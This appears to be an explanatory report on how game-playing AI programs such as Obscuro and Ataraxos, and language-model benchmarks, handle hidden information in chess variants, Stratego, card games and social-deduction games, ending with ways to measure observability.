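Replacing Stockfish's evaluation with a simpler one weakened Obscuro the most, so Obscuro owes much of its strength to knowledge of ordinary chess. But the version with the simpler evaluation still scored 55% against the previous best program, which shows that the new search also helped.

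The benefit of limiting random choice is surprising in a game that requires a mixed strategy. Zhang and Sandholm explain that the calculated probabilities fluctuate, so a move with a small probability may be included only because the calculation has not settled. Being predictable may also hurt more than the test showed, because the opponent was another copy of Obscuro, which didn't try to learn its opponent's habits.

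Extra thinking time helped less as the time per move increased. Doubling the time from 1/16 to 1/8 of a second gave the slower version a score of 56.4% against the faster one, while doubling it from eight to sixteen seconds gave 52.3%.

Even an ideal player would sometimes lose to a weak one. Suppose White advances the c-pawn two squares, Black advances the d-pawn two squares, and White's queen moves to a4. The queen, which Black cannot see, now attacks Black's king along an open diagonal. If Black pushes the d-pawn again, White captures the king on the third move. Obscuro occasionally lost to itself this way, and Zhang and Sandholm think such losses are probably part of the best strategy, since always guarding the diagonal would have its own disadvantages.

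### What Obscuro ignores

Poker programs had to consider every situation in the common-knowledge set, which is far too large to list in Fog of War chess. Obscuro instead considers the positions consistent with its observations, along with those the opponent might think are possible if any of these were the true position, so it never computes the full set. It leaves out positions that matter only through longer chains of reasoning about what each player thinks the other thinks.

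With the usual methods, recalculating part of a strategy can't make the whole strategy easier to exploit, as long as the calculation is exact. Obscuro's shortcut gives up this guarantee, and Zhang and Sandholm had already found an example where an earlier version of the method made a strategy worse.

Kuhn poker shows how this can happen. Suppose the first player uses the same rule to decide which deals to consider. With the queen, this player keeps the two deals that are really possible and the two others that an opponent with the jack or the king would consider. The two deals in which the opponent has the queen drop out. Solving the reduced game for each card gives these strategies:

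| First player's card | Deals left out | Best play in the reduced game |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | Those where the opponent has the jack | Bluff a third of the time |
| Queen | Those where the opponent has the queen | Check, then call a bet a third of the time |
| King | Those where the opponent has the king | Always bet |

Each line is part of some equilibrium of the full game, but no single equilibrium contains all three. If the first player always bets with the king, a check reveals that they do not have it. An opponent with the jack can then bluff every time, and the first player must call with the queen two thirds of the time to make that unprofitable. A first player who calls only a third of the time loses 1/6 of a chip per hand against an opponent who notices, compared with 1/18 in equilibrium.

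Nobody knows how much the shortcut weakens play in Fog of War chess, because the game is too large to solve for comparison. Obscuro still beat its human opponents, at least over 20 games. Zhang and Sandholm argue that the guarantee would mean little here, since it only ensures a strategy no worse than the previous one, and Obscuro's previous strategy is a rough calculation from its last move. Another group has developed a safe version of the shortcut, but Zhang and Sandholm did not use it because it keeps the new strategy close to the old one and would miss bluffs that take many moves to work.

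### How Ataraxos learned Stratego

No program could list the possible arrangements of pieces in Stratego the way Obscuro lists chess positions. Ataraxos, which Sokota and colleagues published in *Nature* in autumn 2026, instead learns to generate likely ones. It started without examples of human play and trained in two stages.

In the first stage, the program played 163 million games against itself. One neural network arranged the pieces and another moved them, and training made decisions more likely when they led to wins. To stop the two sides from endlessly adapting to each other's changes, Sokota and colleagues began with large updates and a strong penalty that pulled the program towards random play, then reduced both the size of the updates and the penalty over time.

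The program stayed weak if the penalty faded too slowly. If it faded too quickly, the program improved fast at first, but then its play lost variety, and after that it learned little and was often easy to exploit.

Apart from the damping, much of this training used standard methods for learning by trial and error. Researchers had long assumed that algorithms built on game theory, such as the one behind DeepNash, would clearly do better in games with hidden information. In June 2026, MIT News reported on a study, co-written by Sokota, that tested this assumption and found that general-purpose trial-and-error methods sometimes won.

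In the second stage, Sokota and colleagues trained a belief network on games between copies of the finished program. The game records included the true identity of every piece, so the network could learn to predict the hidden pieces from what a player had seen. It predicts the pieces one at a time and bases each prediction partly on the earlier ones, so that it does not, for example, place the opponent's only Marshal on two squares.

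### What Ataraxos remembers

Ataraxos has no recurrent memory. Its designers chose what it should remember and built that into the input, much as FEN notation records castling rights in chess. The supplement to the paper lists 455 layers of information about the board and the game so far, each a ten-by-ten grid of numbers. Besides the player's own pieces, the layers record:

- which pieces have moved, and the square where each piece started;
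- which pieces have threatened an enemy piece, moved away from a threat, or passed up a chance to attack;
- which pieces have moved to protect another piece;
- where captured pieces started, where they died and how.

For threats and retreats, the layers also show what the enemy piece was, if it was visible at the time. An opponent's piece that has moved cannot be a Bomb or a Flag, since neither can move. One that fled from a known Colonel is probably not a General, unless the opponent is bluffing. The input also gives a probability for each type of hidden piece, calculated as if the opponent had arranged and moved the pieces at random.

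Another 32 layers record the last 32 moves, one per layer, with −1 on the square the piece left and +1 on the square it reached. The program has the exact recent moves as well as a summary of the whole game. An early retreat still appears in the summary when it is no longer among the last 32 moves.

Sokota and colleagues found that the belief network could do much better for the same amount of computation if it learned directly from the sequence of past positions. The move network did not benefit in the same way, because processing the sequence slowed its training and used more memory. The researchers think this design could still make Ataraxos stronger with more computing power.

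### How Ataraxos looks ahead

During a game, Ataraxos chooses each move as follows:

1. The belief network generates possible arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces. It generates about 1,000 divided by the number of legal moves, so a player with 25 legal moves would get 40 arrangements.
2. The program tries every legal move in every arrangement. It plays each game forward for 40 moves in total, with the move network choosing for both sides after the first move.
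3. The network estimates the result from each final position, and the program averages the estimates for each legal move.
4. The program adjusts its original move probabilities in favour of the moves with better averages, then picks a move at random using the new probabilities.

The simulated players see only what a real player would see, which avoids the strategy fusion that misled the card programs.

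The fourth step works like one extra round of training for the current decision only. If *q*(*a*) is the average result of move *a*, the new probability *π*(*a*) satisfies

log *π*(*a*) = [*q*(*a*) + *α* log *ρ*(*a*) + *β* log *π*₀(*a*)] ÷ (*α* + *β*) + constant,

where *π*₀ is the move network's original policy and *ρ* is a policy that picks a piece and then its move at random. The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. In Stratego, *α* is 0.002 and *β* is 0.02. Suppose two moves start out equally likely under both policies, and the search finds that one is better by 0.02, on a scale where a loss is −1 and a win is 1. That move becomes about 2.5 times as likely as the other.

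Sokota and colleagues tested several versions of the search:

| Version | Elo rating | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 2095 | 2091–2100 |
| Full search | 2218 | 2177–2266 |
| Search with hidden pieces guessed as if the opponent played at random | 2148 | 2108–2188 |
| Search without the pull towards the original policy (*β* = 0) | 1733 | 1701–1761 |

These figures suggest that the belief network matters less than Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) claims when it calls the network the program's key advantage. The full search added 123 points, but search with much cruder guesses added 53, and the confidence intervals for the two versions overlap. The pull towards the original policy mattered far more. Without it, the program learned to exploit peculiarities of its own move network that other opponents did not share, and it played much worse than with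 no search at all.

### The match against Pim Niemeijer

Pim Niemeijer has won four Stratego world championships and has spent over 600 weeks as the top-ranked player, longer than anyone else. In 2025, he played 20 games against the program Ataraxos over three weeks. He received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four.

Niemeijer had a chance to exploit the program because he knew its strategy would not change and had time to prepare between games. The former world champion Vincent de Boer considered this a large handicap for Ataraxos. The long series is also stronger evidence than a few games, because good Stratego players have to take risks and often lose to weaker players. At the 2025 World Championship that August, Ataraxos won 38 and lost two of its 40 demonstration games against attendees.

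Players told Sokota and colleagues that the program's pieces were unusually hard to identify from the way they moved. It put its Flag in a back corner, a position people consider hard to defend, more often than they do. It also used some bluffs less often than humans do and tried others that humans thought far too risky. Its opponents thought it seemed strangely lucky, as if it always had the right piece in the right place.

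Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices. Self-play used 16 Nvidia H100 chips for a week, and training the belief network used four for four days. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash would have cost between $3 million and $4.5 million, based partly on one of its developers' memory of the training time. DeepNash also played about 5.5 billion training games, over 30 times as many as Ataraxos, so the saving did not come only from faster software.

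DeepNash and Ataraxos never played each other. Sokota and colleagues asked DeepMind for a match and offered to build whatever it required, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked. At the world championships, Ataraxos had a better record (38–2) than DeepNash (19–9), but they faced different opponents. Stronger evidence in favour of Ataraxos is that it clearly beat Niemeijer in a long match, while DeepNash lost to him.

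### Barrage Stratego, Hanabi and dou dizhu

Sokota and colleagues used the same general design for three other games. Barrage Stratego gives each player only eight pieces, and its games are shorter and riskier. The belief network was not ready when the tests began, so Ataraxos played the first three series without search:

| Opponent | World ranking | Search | Wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
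| Axel Hangg | 4 | No | 29 | 17 | 4 |
| Sébastien Crot | 3 | No | 36 | 12 | 2 |
| Pim Niemeijer | 1 | No | 26 | 21 | 3 |
| Pim Niemeijer | 1 | Yes | 31 | 14 | 5 |

The policy learned through self-play was therefore already strong enough to beat top humans at Barrage. The program did better against Niemeijer with search, even though he had already played 50 games against a similar version. But chance could explain a difference of five wins in 50 games, so the rating tests are better evidence that search helps.

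In Hanabi, two to five players cooperate to play cards in order. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see everyone's cards except their own and rely on limited hints from the others. Ataraxos set new records for every number of players. With five players, it got a perfect score of 25 in 26.8% of games without search and in 58.1% when all five players used search. With two players, search raised the rate of perfect scores from 69.6% to 77.5%. Search helped more with five players because each player who searched improved the team's result.

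Dou dizhu is a Chinese card game in which one player, the landlord, competes against two cooperating players, the peasants. Ataraxos beat the previous best program, PerfectDou, by an average of 0.199 points over 10,000 deals that the two programs played from both sides. Search especially helped the peasants, who have to coordinate without telling each other what they hold. These results show that Ataraxos plays Hanabi and dou dizhu better than earlier programs, but Sokota and colleagues did not test it against human experts in either game.

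### Listing possibilities or generating them

Obscuro and Ataraxos both reason about a sample of what might be hidden, but they get their samples differently:

| | Obscuro | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Source of hypotheses | A complete list of possible positions | A neural network that generates likely arrangements |
| How it samples them | New positions at random, all equally likely | According to learned probabilities |
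| How it looks ahead | Builds a tree and recalculates both players' strategies | Plays each move forward with a fixed policy, then adjusts its own policy once |
| How it evaluates positions | Stockfish 14 | Its own move network |
| Equipment during play | A desktop computer with a six-core processor | A single H100 chip is enough for about 1.3 seconds per move |

Obscuro's list always contains the real position, but the sample drawn from it may not. The list does not show which positions are likely, so a strange arrangement of pieces is as likely to be sampled as a sensible one. Ataraxos concentrates on likely arrangements, but it learned what is likely from its own games, so a human who sets up the pieces very differently could mislead it. To reduce this risk, Sokota and colleagues randomly switched off parts of the belief network during training, a standard way to make a network rely less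 on narrow patterns.

Obscuro can keep extending its search tree and improving its strategy as long as it has time, whereas Ataraxos adjusts its policy only once, so extra computing time eventually stops helping it. Each group suggests borrowing from the other's approach. Sokota and colleagues propose adding Obscuro's kind of search to Ataraxos, while Zhang and Sandholm propose learning an evaluation function for Obscuro and sampling positions according to how an opponent is likely to play.

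### Known rules and fast simulators

Both programs need someone to give them the exact rules. Obscuro uses the rules to list every position that fits its observations, which it could not do without knowing how the pieces move. It also depends on an evaluation function that chess programmers had already developed for a closely related game, and most games with hidden information have no closely related game that already has one.

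Ataraxos needs a fast simulator to produce enough experience, though it does not need an existing evaluation function. Its self-play took 208 billion steps, and Sokota and colleagues wrote a simulator for graphics chips that could update millions of boards per second. The program also uses the simulator during play to test each move 40 moves ahead. Sokota and colleagues limit their claim about practical uses to problems for which a fast and accurate simulator can be built. Such simulators are rarely available for negotiations and military conflicts, which they mention as examples of hidden information.

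A program might instead learn the rules from experience. *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model* (2025) introduces LAMIR, which learns a simplified model of a game with hidden information and uses it to look ahead. With a large enough model, LAMIR learned the exact structure of the games. A smaller model grouped similar situations to keep each subgame small enough to solve, and it still improved the play of programs that had already been trained. LAMIR's search doesn't have to be given the rules, but the program still needs enough experience of the game to learn them.

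## How do language models fare when part of the game is hidden?

A language model can lose a game with hidden information because it loses track of what it has seen, makes wrong inferences from it, or chooses a move that doesn't follow from its inferences. In Battleship, a model might lose track of its miss at E5. It might keep track of the miss but misjudge where the carrier could still fit. Or it might infer that a ship is probably at F6 and then fire somewhere else. All these mistakes waste shots, so the final score doesn't show which one the model made.

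Researchers can tell them apart by giving a model the facts it should have remembered, or by asking what it believes and checking whether its moves match. The Collaborative Battleship study did something similar by letting a program choose the shots, which showed that two of the models had been getting useful answers but failing to make good use of them.

### Forgetting what was on the screen

*Beyond the Current Observation* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces RNG-Bench, a benchmark of two games that require a player to use information it can no longer see. In Matching Pairs, the player turns over two face-down cards at a time and removes them if they match. Otherwise, the cards are turned face down again. In 3D Maze, the player must find the exit while seeing only the view from its current position. In the hardest settings, a single game takes up about 128,000 tokens (word fragments)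 of context and includes about 350 images.

The table shows results for five models from 2026, playing alone.

| Model | Pairs found on a 10-by-10 board | 13-by-13 mazes solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 62.3% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.0% | 50% |
| Seed 2.0 Lite | 43.2% | 20% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 38.0% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 25.3% | 0% |

The maze results are all multiples of 10%, so they probably come from a small number of mazes.

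For Matching Pairs, the published figures imply that each model had about 250 responses to clear a board of 50 pairs. A player with perfect memory needs about 80 turns on average, so it would have finished even if each card flip took a separate response. A player with no memory would have found only one to three pairs by luck. GPT-5.4 found about 31 pairs, so it remembered many of the cards but far from all of them.

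To measure how much forgetting costs, Ding and colleagues ran each model twice on the same board or maze. In one run, the model had only its own history of the game. In the other, it also received an up-to-date record of the hidden information, such as a map of the cards it had already seen. If *S* is the score without this help and *S*\* is the score with it, then

memory gap = (1 − *S* ÷ *S*\*) × 100%.

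A gap of 50% means the model scored twice as high with the record as without it. The gaps were 46 to 51 points in Matching Pairs and 31 to 41 points in the maze. Ding and colleagues conclude that forgetting caused most of the errors.

The measure can't distinguish forgetting a card from misreading it, because the record corrects both mistakes. Misreading may matter a good deal. When models competed on the same board using pictures of cards, Gemini 3.1 Pro won all 16 of its games. Qwen3.5-397B had found the fewest pairs when playing alone with pictures, but it ranked first in a text version of the contest, according to HyperAI's summary of the paper by Ding and colleagues.

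Training can reduce the problem. The small model Qwen3.5-9B originally found no pairs and solved no mazes on large boards. After training on 32,000 games of perfect play on smaller boards, it found 14.6% of the pairs but still solved no mazes. When 6,000 of those games were replaced with successful games by larger models, it found 29.5% of the pairs and solved 10% of the mazes. This may be because a perfect player never shows how to recover from a mistake. The model trained on the mixed games also gained 5.2 points on EMemBench, a separate memory test.

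### Remembering too little or too much

In *EMemBench* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an agent plays a game and then answers about 80 questions about what happened, such as what it did four steps before it first went to sleep. Some are trick questions about events that never happened. The games are 15 text adventures and Crafter, a survival game with images.

GPT-5.1 answered 49.7% of the questions about the text adventures correctly with its record of the game in the prompt. It did well on questions that required a single fact (76.7%) but poorly on those that required combining facts (35.7%) or working out where things were (34.5%). In Crafter, it answered only 17.6% of spatial questions correctly.

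The researchers also gave the models separate memory systems, which store notes and retrieve them when needed. The best of these raised Qwen3-32B from 44.9% to 51.9% but left GPT-5.1 almost unchanged at 49.9%. However, the memory systems had large, opposite effects on how GPT-5.1 handled two types of question. With them, it correctly answered at most 51.4% of the single-fact questions, down from 76.7%, but at least 73.5% of the trap questions, up from 46.9%. A model that finds no relevant note may be more willing to say that a question has no answer.

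A complete record of the game can also cause problems. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested models including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 Atari games, pausing the action while the model was thinking. Its standard memory holds the last three turns and the last three turns in which the model scored or lost a life, which takes about 5,000 tokens. The alternative, a full transcript, can exceed 100,000 tokens. With the transcript, models often got stuck repeating an old sequence of actions, whatever the new images showed.

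Some models, especially the weaker ones, also followed old text that contradicted the current picture. But text could also help. In Breakout, the screen shows no ball after the player loses one, and the game stalls until the player serves again. A written notice that a life had been lost made it easier for a model to realise it had to serve.

The right amount of memory may also depend on how an agent controls the game. *GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a memory of the most recent rounds and tested them on 34 browser games. It reports that the trade-offs of a longer memory differed between agents that sent mouse and keyboard commands and those that chose named actions such as "jump".

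### Drawing the wrong conclusions

In very small games, researchers can calculate what a player ought to believe at every decision. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) did this in *Instrumenting Failure*, using five two-player games:

- Kuhn poker, the three-card game described earlier;
- Leduc poker, which adds a shared card and a second round of betting;
- Goofspiel with four cards, in which both players bid at the same time;
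- Liar's Dice with one die each;
- Dark Hex on a two-by-two board, in which players cannot see each other's stones.

Three fairly small open models (Qwen2.5-14B, OLMo-2-13B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral Nemo) played against four kinds of opponent. Each model played without memory of earlier hands, then with a one-line running summary, and then with the summary and a transcript of recent hands. At each decision, the model chose an action and, in a separate reply, gave probabilities for what the opponent was hiding.

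Kingston and colleagues compared these probabilities with the correct ones for an opponent who plays an equilibrium strategy. They measured the distance between the two sets as half the sum of the absolute differences, which ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose a model playing Kuhn poker has the queen and checks, and the opponent bets. In equilibrium, the opponent always bets with the king and bluffs with the jack a third of the time, so the correct probabilities are 75% for the king and 25% for the jack. A model that assigned 50% to each would be 0.25 away.

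Without memory, the models' stated beliefs were on average 0.250 to 0.288 away from the correct ones, even though the prompt explained how to update them in three steps. An agent that always gave every possibility equal probability would have been 0.34 to 0.35 away, so the models closed only 16% to 29% of the gap between that agent and the correct beliefs. They also did worse than an agent that never updated its starting probabilities, whose average distance ranged from 0.17 to 0.23 across the tests.

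Adding memory made the stated beliefs less accurate. With the summary and transcript, Qwen's average distance rose from about 0.25 to 0.30, and the other two models got worse by similar amounts. Records of earlier hands can reveal an opponent's habits, but they don't help calculate what an equilibrium opponent holds now, so the extra text may have distracted the models.

A model's statements may not be the best evidence of what it has inferred. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained simple linear models, called probes, to predict hidden facts from the internal states of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B just before each model acted. The hidden facts included an opponent's card in a larger version of Kuhn poker and the identity of the impostor in a word game called The Chameleon.

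In four of five comparisons, the probes were more accurate than the model's own answers. The probes might have been doing the inference themselves, so Sobotka and colleagues trained the same kind of predictor directly on the information in the prompt. These predictors came close to the probes' accuracy only when estimating how often an opponent chose each action. On two harder tasks they did little better than chance, which suggests that the language model had done some of the reasoning.

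These internal beliefs became less accurate when an inference took several steps, were influenced too much by the first and latest observations, and moved further from Bayes' rule as a game went on.

### Failing to act on a belief

Kingston and colleagues also checked whether each action was the best one available given the model's own stated belief. The models chose the best action in 39% to 53% of cases, while random choices would have done so in 36% to 38%. Part of the reason is that the models often ignored the situation. In ten of 38 combinations of model, game and opponent where equilibrium play depends on the situation, the model made the same choice every time it had the same options.

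Excluding the combinations where a model mostly repeated itself, Qwen's actions matched its stated beliefs 19 percentage points more often than chance, and Mistral's did so 17 points more often. OLMo's matched slightly less often than chance.

The repetition came partly from the test settings, because the main experiment always took the model's most likely reply. With a little randomness, the action never changed in 5 of the 46 combinations that the researchers could assess, down from 16. The results on beliefs hardly changed.

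Differences between the prompts may also explain the mismatch between belief and action. The question about beliefs included an instruction to assume an opponent with no weaknesses to exploit, while the request for an action didn't describe the opponent, so a model might have based its two answers on different opponents.

Sobotka and colleagues found a similar mismatch between models' actions and their internal beliefs. They calculated that the models would have earned more in about 95% of games by choosing the best action for the beliefs that the probes detected. When the researchers wrote those beliefs into the prompt, the models followed them more closely but did not consistently earn more. In at least one of the games, the prompt told the model to reply with only a single letter, so it could not reason in writing before acting.

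When Ding and colleagues asked models to write out a map as they explored a maze, Seed 2.0 Lite solved more mazes. But according to HyperAI's summary, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B drew accurate maps and gained little from them.

### Stronger models in unfamiliar card games

Stronger models do much better, at least in short games. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) built a program that invents two-player betting games, so that a model cannot have memorized the solution. In one game, each player gets three cards from a deck of eight and may peek at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50% chance of having to pay a chip.

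Twelve models played more than 40,000 matches across 50 such games, swapping seats between the two matches of each pair. At each turn, they received the rules and everything they had observed so far, so forgetting was much less of a problem than in RNG-Bench.

| Model | Tested in 2026 | Average lead over the field, in chips per game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | +0.72 |
| GPT-5.4 | April–May | +0.64 |
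| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September | +0.63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April–May | +0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | April–May | +0.45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | +0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | April–May | −2.56 |

The differences among the top four are too small to rank them. The models tested in September also played fewer opponents, so their results are less certain.

Shadarevian and colleagues could calculate an equilibrium for 27 of the games. Against it, the five strongest models broke even, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. In 99.1% of its decisions, GPT-6 Astra chose a move at least as good as any alternative.

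As with the card programs described earlier, breaking even against an equilibrium opponent doesn't prove that a player is hard to beat. The language models seldom randomised, and the strongest gave almost the same answer every time. Shadarevian and colleagues calculated that an opponent could gain only about 0.06 chips per deal from this against the best models. But they assumed that the model played its other moves according to the equilibrium, so the full loss from being predictable could be higher.

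Another of their experiments helps show where models go wrong. The models played against fixed programs, with and without a written description of the program's strategy. On five solved games, a score of 0 means the worst possible response to the program and 1 means the best.

| Model | Strategy described | Strategy hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
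| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

When GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 knew how the opponent played, they chose nearly perfect responses. Their losses came from not knowing the strategy, which they had little chance to discover in a single deal. The description of the opponent's strategy did not help Llama 3.3 70B at all, so it must have had trouble reasoning from the strategy or acting on its conclusions, as the smaller models did in *Instrumenting Failure*. The estimates are rough because they cover only five games, and scores slightly above 1 are due to luck in the deals.

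The gap between the strongest and weakest models grew most in games where the value of a move depended heavily on what would happen later in the deal. It grew much less in games where a player's own private cards mattered more. Reasoning about the opponent brought no measurable advantage, though a series of deals against the same opponent would have been a better test.

### Chess, poker and Werewolf in one arena

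Kaggle's Game Arena, which held the chess matches described earlier, added poker and Werewolf in February 2026. In Werewolf, most players are villagers who try to identify the werewolves hidden among them, using only conversation and votes. Chess and Werewolf require very different skills, but Kelly (2026) reported in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in both.

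By November, the arena had ten games and 39 models. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) combined each model's results into a single rating, giving each game equal weight. Five of the games are board games, including chess and checkers, in which players can see everything. The others hide something, such as the opponent's cards in poker or what each side wants in a bargaining game. Gemini 4 Carbon led with a rating of 424, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon at 361, Claude Fable 5.2 at 356 and GPT-6 Astra at 313. Google makes the Gemini models and also runs the arena.

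Models with similar overall ratings can have different strengths. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were almost level in the arena's first results, at 247 and 243. Opus 5 won their match-ups in every board game except chess, while Sol won at bargaining and took 118 of their 200 poker matches. But each model also did more reasoning in the games where it was stronger. Opus 5 wrote 1.7 to 2.9 times as much per turn as Sol in the board games, and Sol wrote over twice as much as Opus 5 in poker and bargaining. The difference may therefore reflect how much each model reasoned as well as how well it handled hidden information.

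Language models can get better at games with hidden roles through practice. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (November 2026), He, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on three social games that involve cooperating with teammates and inferring hidden roles. Its win rate against the much larger Gemma 3 27B rose from 33% to 81%. On three games it had not trained on, the rate rose from 39% to 54%. Better prompts alone added only about six points.

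Stronger models can also coordinate deception. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) had several models play Blood on the Clocktower, a more complex relative of Werewolf. He describes models on the evil team planning and carrying out elaborate bluffs together, and models on the good team reasoning together to expose them. He also found that the models were still limited in their ability to plan far ahead.

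### Why visible games once looked harder

Hidden information does not always seem to make games harder for language models. In 2024, Jinhao Duan and colleagues tested language models on GTBench, a set of games, and found that they did worse in deterministic games with no hidden information than in games with chance or hidden information.

One likely reason is luck. In tic-tac-toe, a single bad move against a perfect opponent loses the game. In Kuhn poker, never bluffing costs the second player at most 1/9 of a chip per hand, even against an opponent who exploits it. The result of a single hand typically varies by about 1.2 chips either way, so it would take roughly 450 hands to clearly distinguish that loss from chance. To deal with this, Game Arena had each pair of models play an average of 79 poker matches of 100 hands each, compared with 12 games of chess.

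A model's score also depends on how strong its opponents are. Ordinary tree search plays small games with no hidden information extremely well and exploits every mistake. When cards are hidden, it needs special methods to avoid the errors described earlier. A simple search program is therefore a weaker opponent in those games, and a model could score better against it without playing any better.

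Some results from 2026 look like the GTBench pattern. In Rada and Lisý's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 lost at Connect Four to a tree search program, yet the strongest models in *GENSTRAT* broke even against equilibrium play in games with hidden cards. But the Connect Four program exploited any error it could find, while an equilibrium strategy doesn't try to. The betting games that *GENSTRAT* could solve were also among the simpler ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro never lost at tic-tac-toe, which is simpler still.

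RNG-Bench avoids these problems by comparing a model with itself at the same game. In single-player Matching Pairs, the model played the same board with and without a record of what it had already seen. Having the record roughly doubled its score.

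## Can observability be measured, and does less of it make a game harder?

The Matching Pairs comparison works because only the amount of information changes between the two runs. To compare Stratego with poker, or either with chess, researchers need a number for how much information each game hides. Several such measures exist, and they rank the same games differently.

### How much is hidden

The simplest measure is the number of possibilities. Most of the figures below come from Sokota and colleagues and from *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*. The last column gives log₂ of each count, which is the number of bits a player would be missing if all possibilities were equally likely.

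| Game | What the number counts | Number | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas hold'em | Two-card hands | 1,326 | 10 |
| Fog of War chess | Positions in one player's information set | Up to about 10⁹ | 30 |
| Battleship | Placements of the enemy fleet | Tens of billions | 35 |
| Fog of War chess | Histories in the common-knowledge set | About 10¹⁸ | 60 |
| Dou dizhu | Complete deals | Over 3 × 10²⁴ | 81 |
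| Hanabi, five players | Complete deals | Over 5 × 10²⁷ | 92 |
| Stratego | Arrangements of the pieces | Over 10³³ | 110 |

These numbers count different things. A Hanabi deal includes everyone's cards, but each player sees every hand except their own. In a five-player game, each of the four cards in that hand is one of 25 kinds, so there are at most 25⁴ = 390,625 possible hands. A peasant in dou dizhu holds 17 of the 54 cards, and the remaining 37 can be split between the other two players in about 16 billion ways, or fewer if we ignore suits, which don't matter. A single dou dizhu player therefore faces no more hidden possibilities than a Battleship player does. The larger numbers matter mainly to a program that reasons about what players believe about each other's cards.

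A count also gives unlikely possibilities the same weight as likely ones. If a player is 99% sure of one position and a billion others share the remaining 1% equally, the count gives about 30 bits of missing information, but the entropy of the player's belief is only about 0.4 bits.

Some hidden facts have no effect on play. Suppose each Battleship player also secretly decided which end of each ship was the front. With five ships, each player would have 2⁵ = 32 times as many possible fleets, but the game would be as hard as before.

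### How fast play reveals it

In their artificial games, Long and colleagues varied how quickly the players' information sets shrank, a rate they call the disambiguation factor. At 0, players never learn anything directly about each other's private information, and at 1 they learn everything immediately. Between these values, the factor is the probability that the information set is halved each time a player is about to move. After each halving, it can be halved again with the same probability, so a factor of 0.6 means an average of 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5 halvings per move.

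The disambiguation factor measured close to 0.6 in both skat and hearts, because every card played rules out many deals. It measured 0 in Kuhn poker, because nobody shows a card until the end. A bet in Kuhn poker is still evidence, since it makes a king more likely without ruling out a jack, but the factor doesn't reflect this because it depends only on the size of the information set.

A single rate also cannot describe a game in which players gain and lose information during play. In Fog of War chess, the number of positions a player considers possible can rise from hundreds to millions and fall back to hundreds within a few moves.

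Slower disclosure did not always make the artificial games harder to play well. A player who moved at random lost least to an equilibrium player when the game revealed little, and did much worse as the rate of disclosure rose. Long and colleagues explain that when players know very little, luck decides more games and even perfect play helps less. Programs that used the shortcut of treating hidden cards as visible did worst at middling rates of disclosure.

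### How well observations separate states

A third measure is how well a single observation distinguishes between states. Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour (2007), in *The Value of Observation for Monitoring Dynamic Systems*, introduced it as the "value of observation", and later work calls it γ-observability. Take two beliefs about the current state, *b* and *b*′. Each predicts how likely every observation is. The value of γ is the largest number for which every such pair satisfies

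distance between the predictions ≥ γ × distance between the beliefs,

where the distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability.

γ is 0 when observations reveal nothing, and 1 only when every observation identifies the state. In an example from Even-Dar and colleagues, a sensor reports a random state with probability ε and the true state otherwise, so γ is 1 − ε.

A high γ makes planning easier because it limits how much an agent has to remember. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, compared an agent that has the correct belief with one that starts by treating all *S* states as equally likely. Both then see the same observations and apply Bayes' rule. After *t* steps, the expected distance between their beliefs is at most

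*S*(1 − γ⁴)ᵗ.

With 12 states, this limit falls below 0.1 after five steps if γ is 0.9, and after 75 steps if γ is 0.5. An agent can forget anything older than that with little loss, so a planner only has to consider short recent histories. This is true no matter how the hidden state changes over time.

The resulting method takes quasipolynomial time, meaning that the exponent grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. For a problem of size 1,000, *n* to the power log₂ *n* is about 10³⁰. That is far less than 2ⁿ, which is about 10³⁰¹, but still far too many steps to run in practice. Golowich and colleagues also proved that no polynomial-time method exists, assuming that certain logic problems take exponential time. Informative observations therefore make planning much easier, but not as easy as seeing the whole state.

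γ can be 0 even when observations distinguish every pair of states. Suppose two coins lie under a cloth. Each turn, a referee randomly either turns both over or leaves both alone, then shows the player one at random. Any two arrangements differ in at least one coin, so the player can tell them apart by seeing that coin. But the player can never learn whether the coins match, because the visible coin is equally likely to be heads or tails in either case. Golowich and colleagues proved that planning can remain very hard in problems like this, where γ is 0.

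Battleship also has a γ of 0. On the three-by-three board, a ship in the top row and a ship in the bottom row both give a miss at the centre, so a player certain of the first and a player certain of the second would predict the same answer. A game can have a γ above 0 only if it has at least as many possible observations as states. Battleship has tens of billions of possible fleet arrangements and only a handful of possible answers, so it scores the same as a game that reveals nothing.

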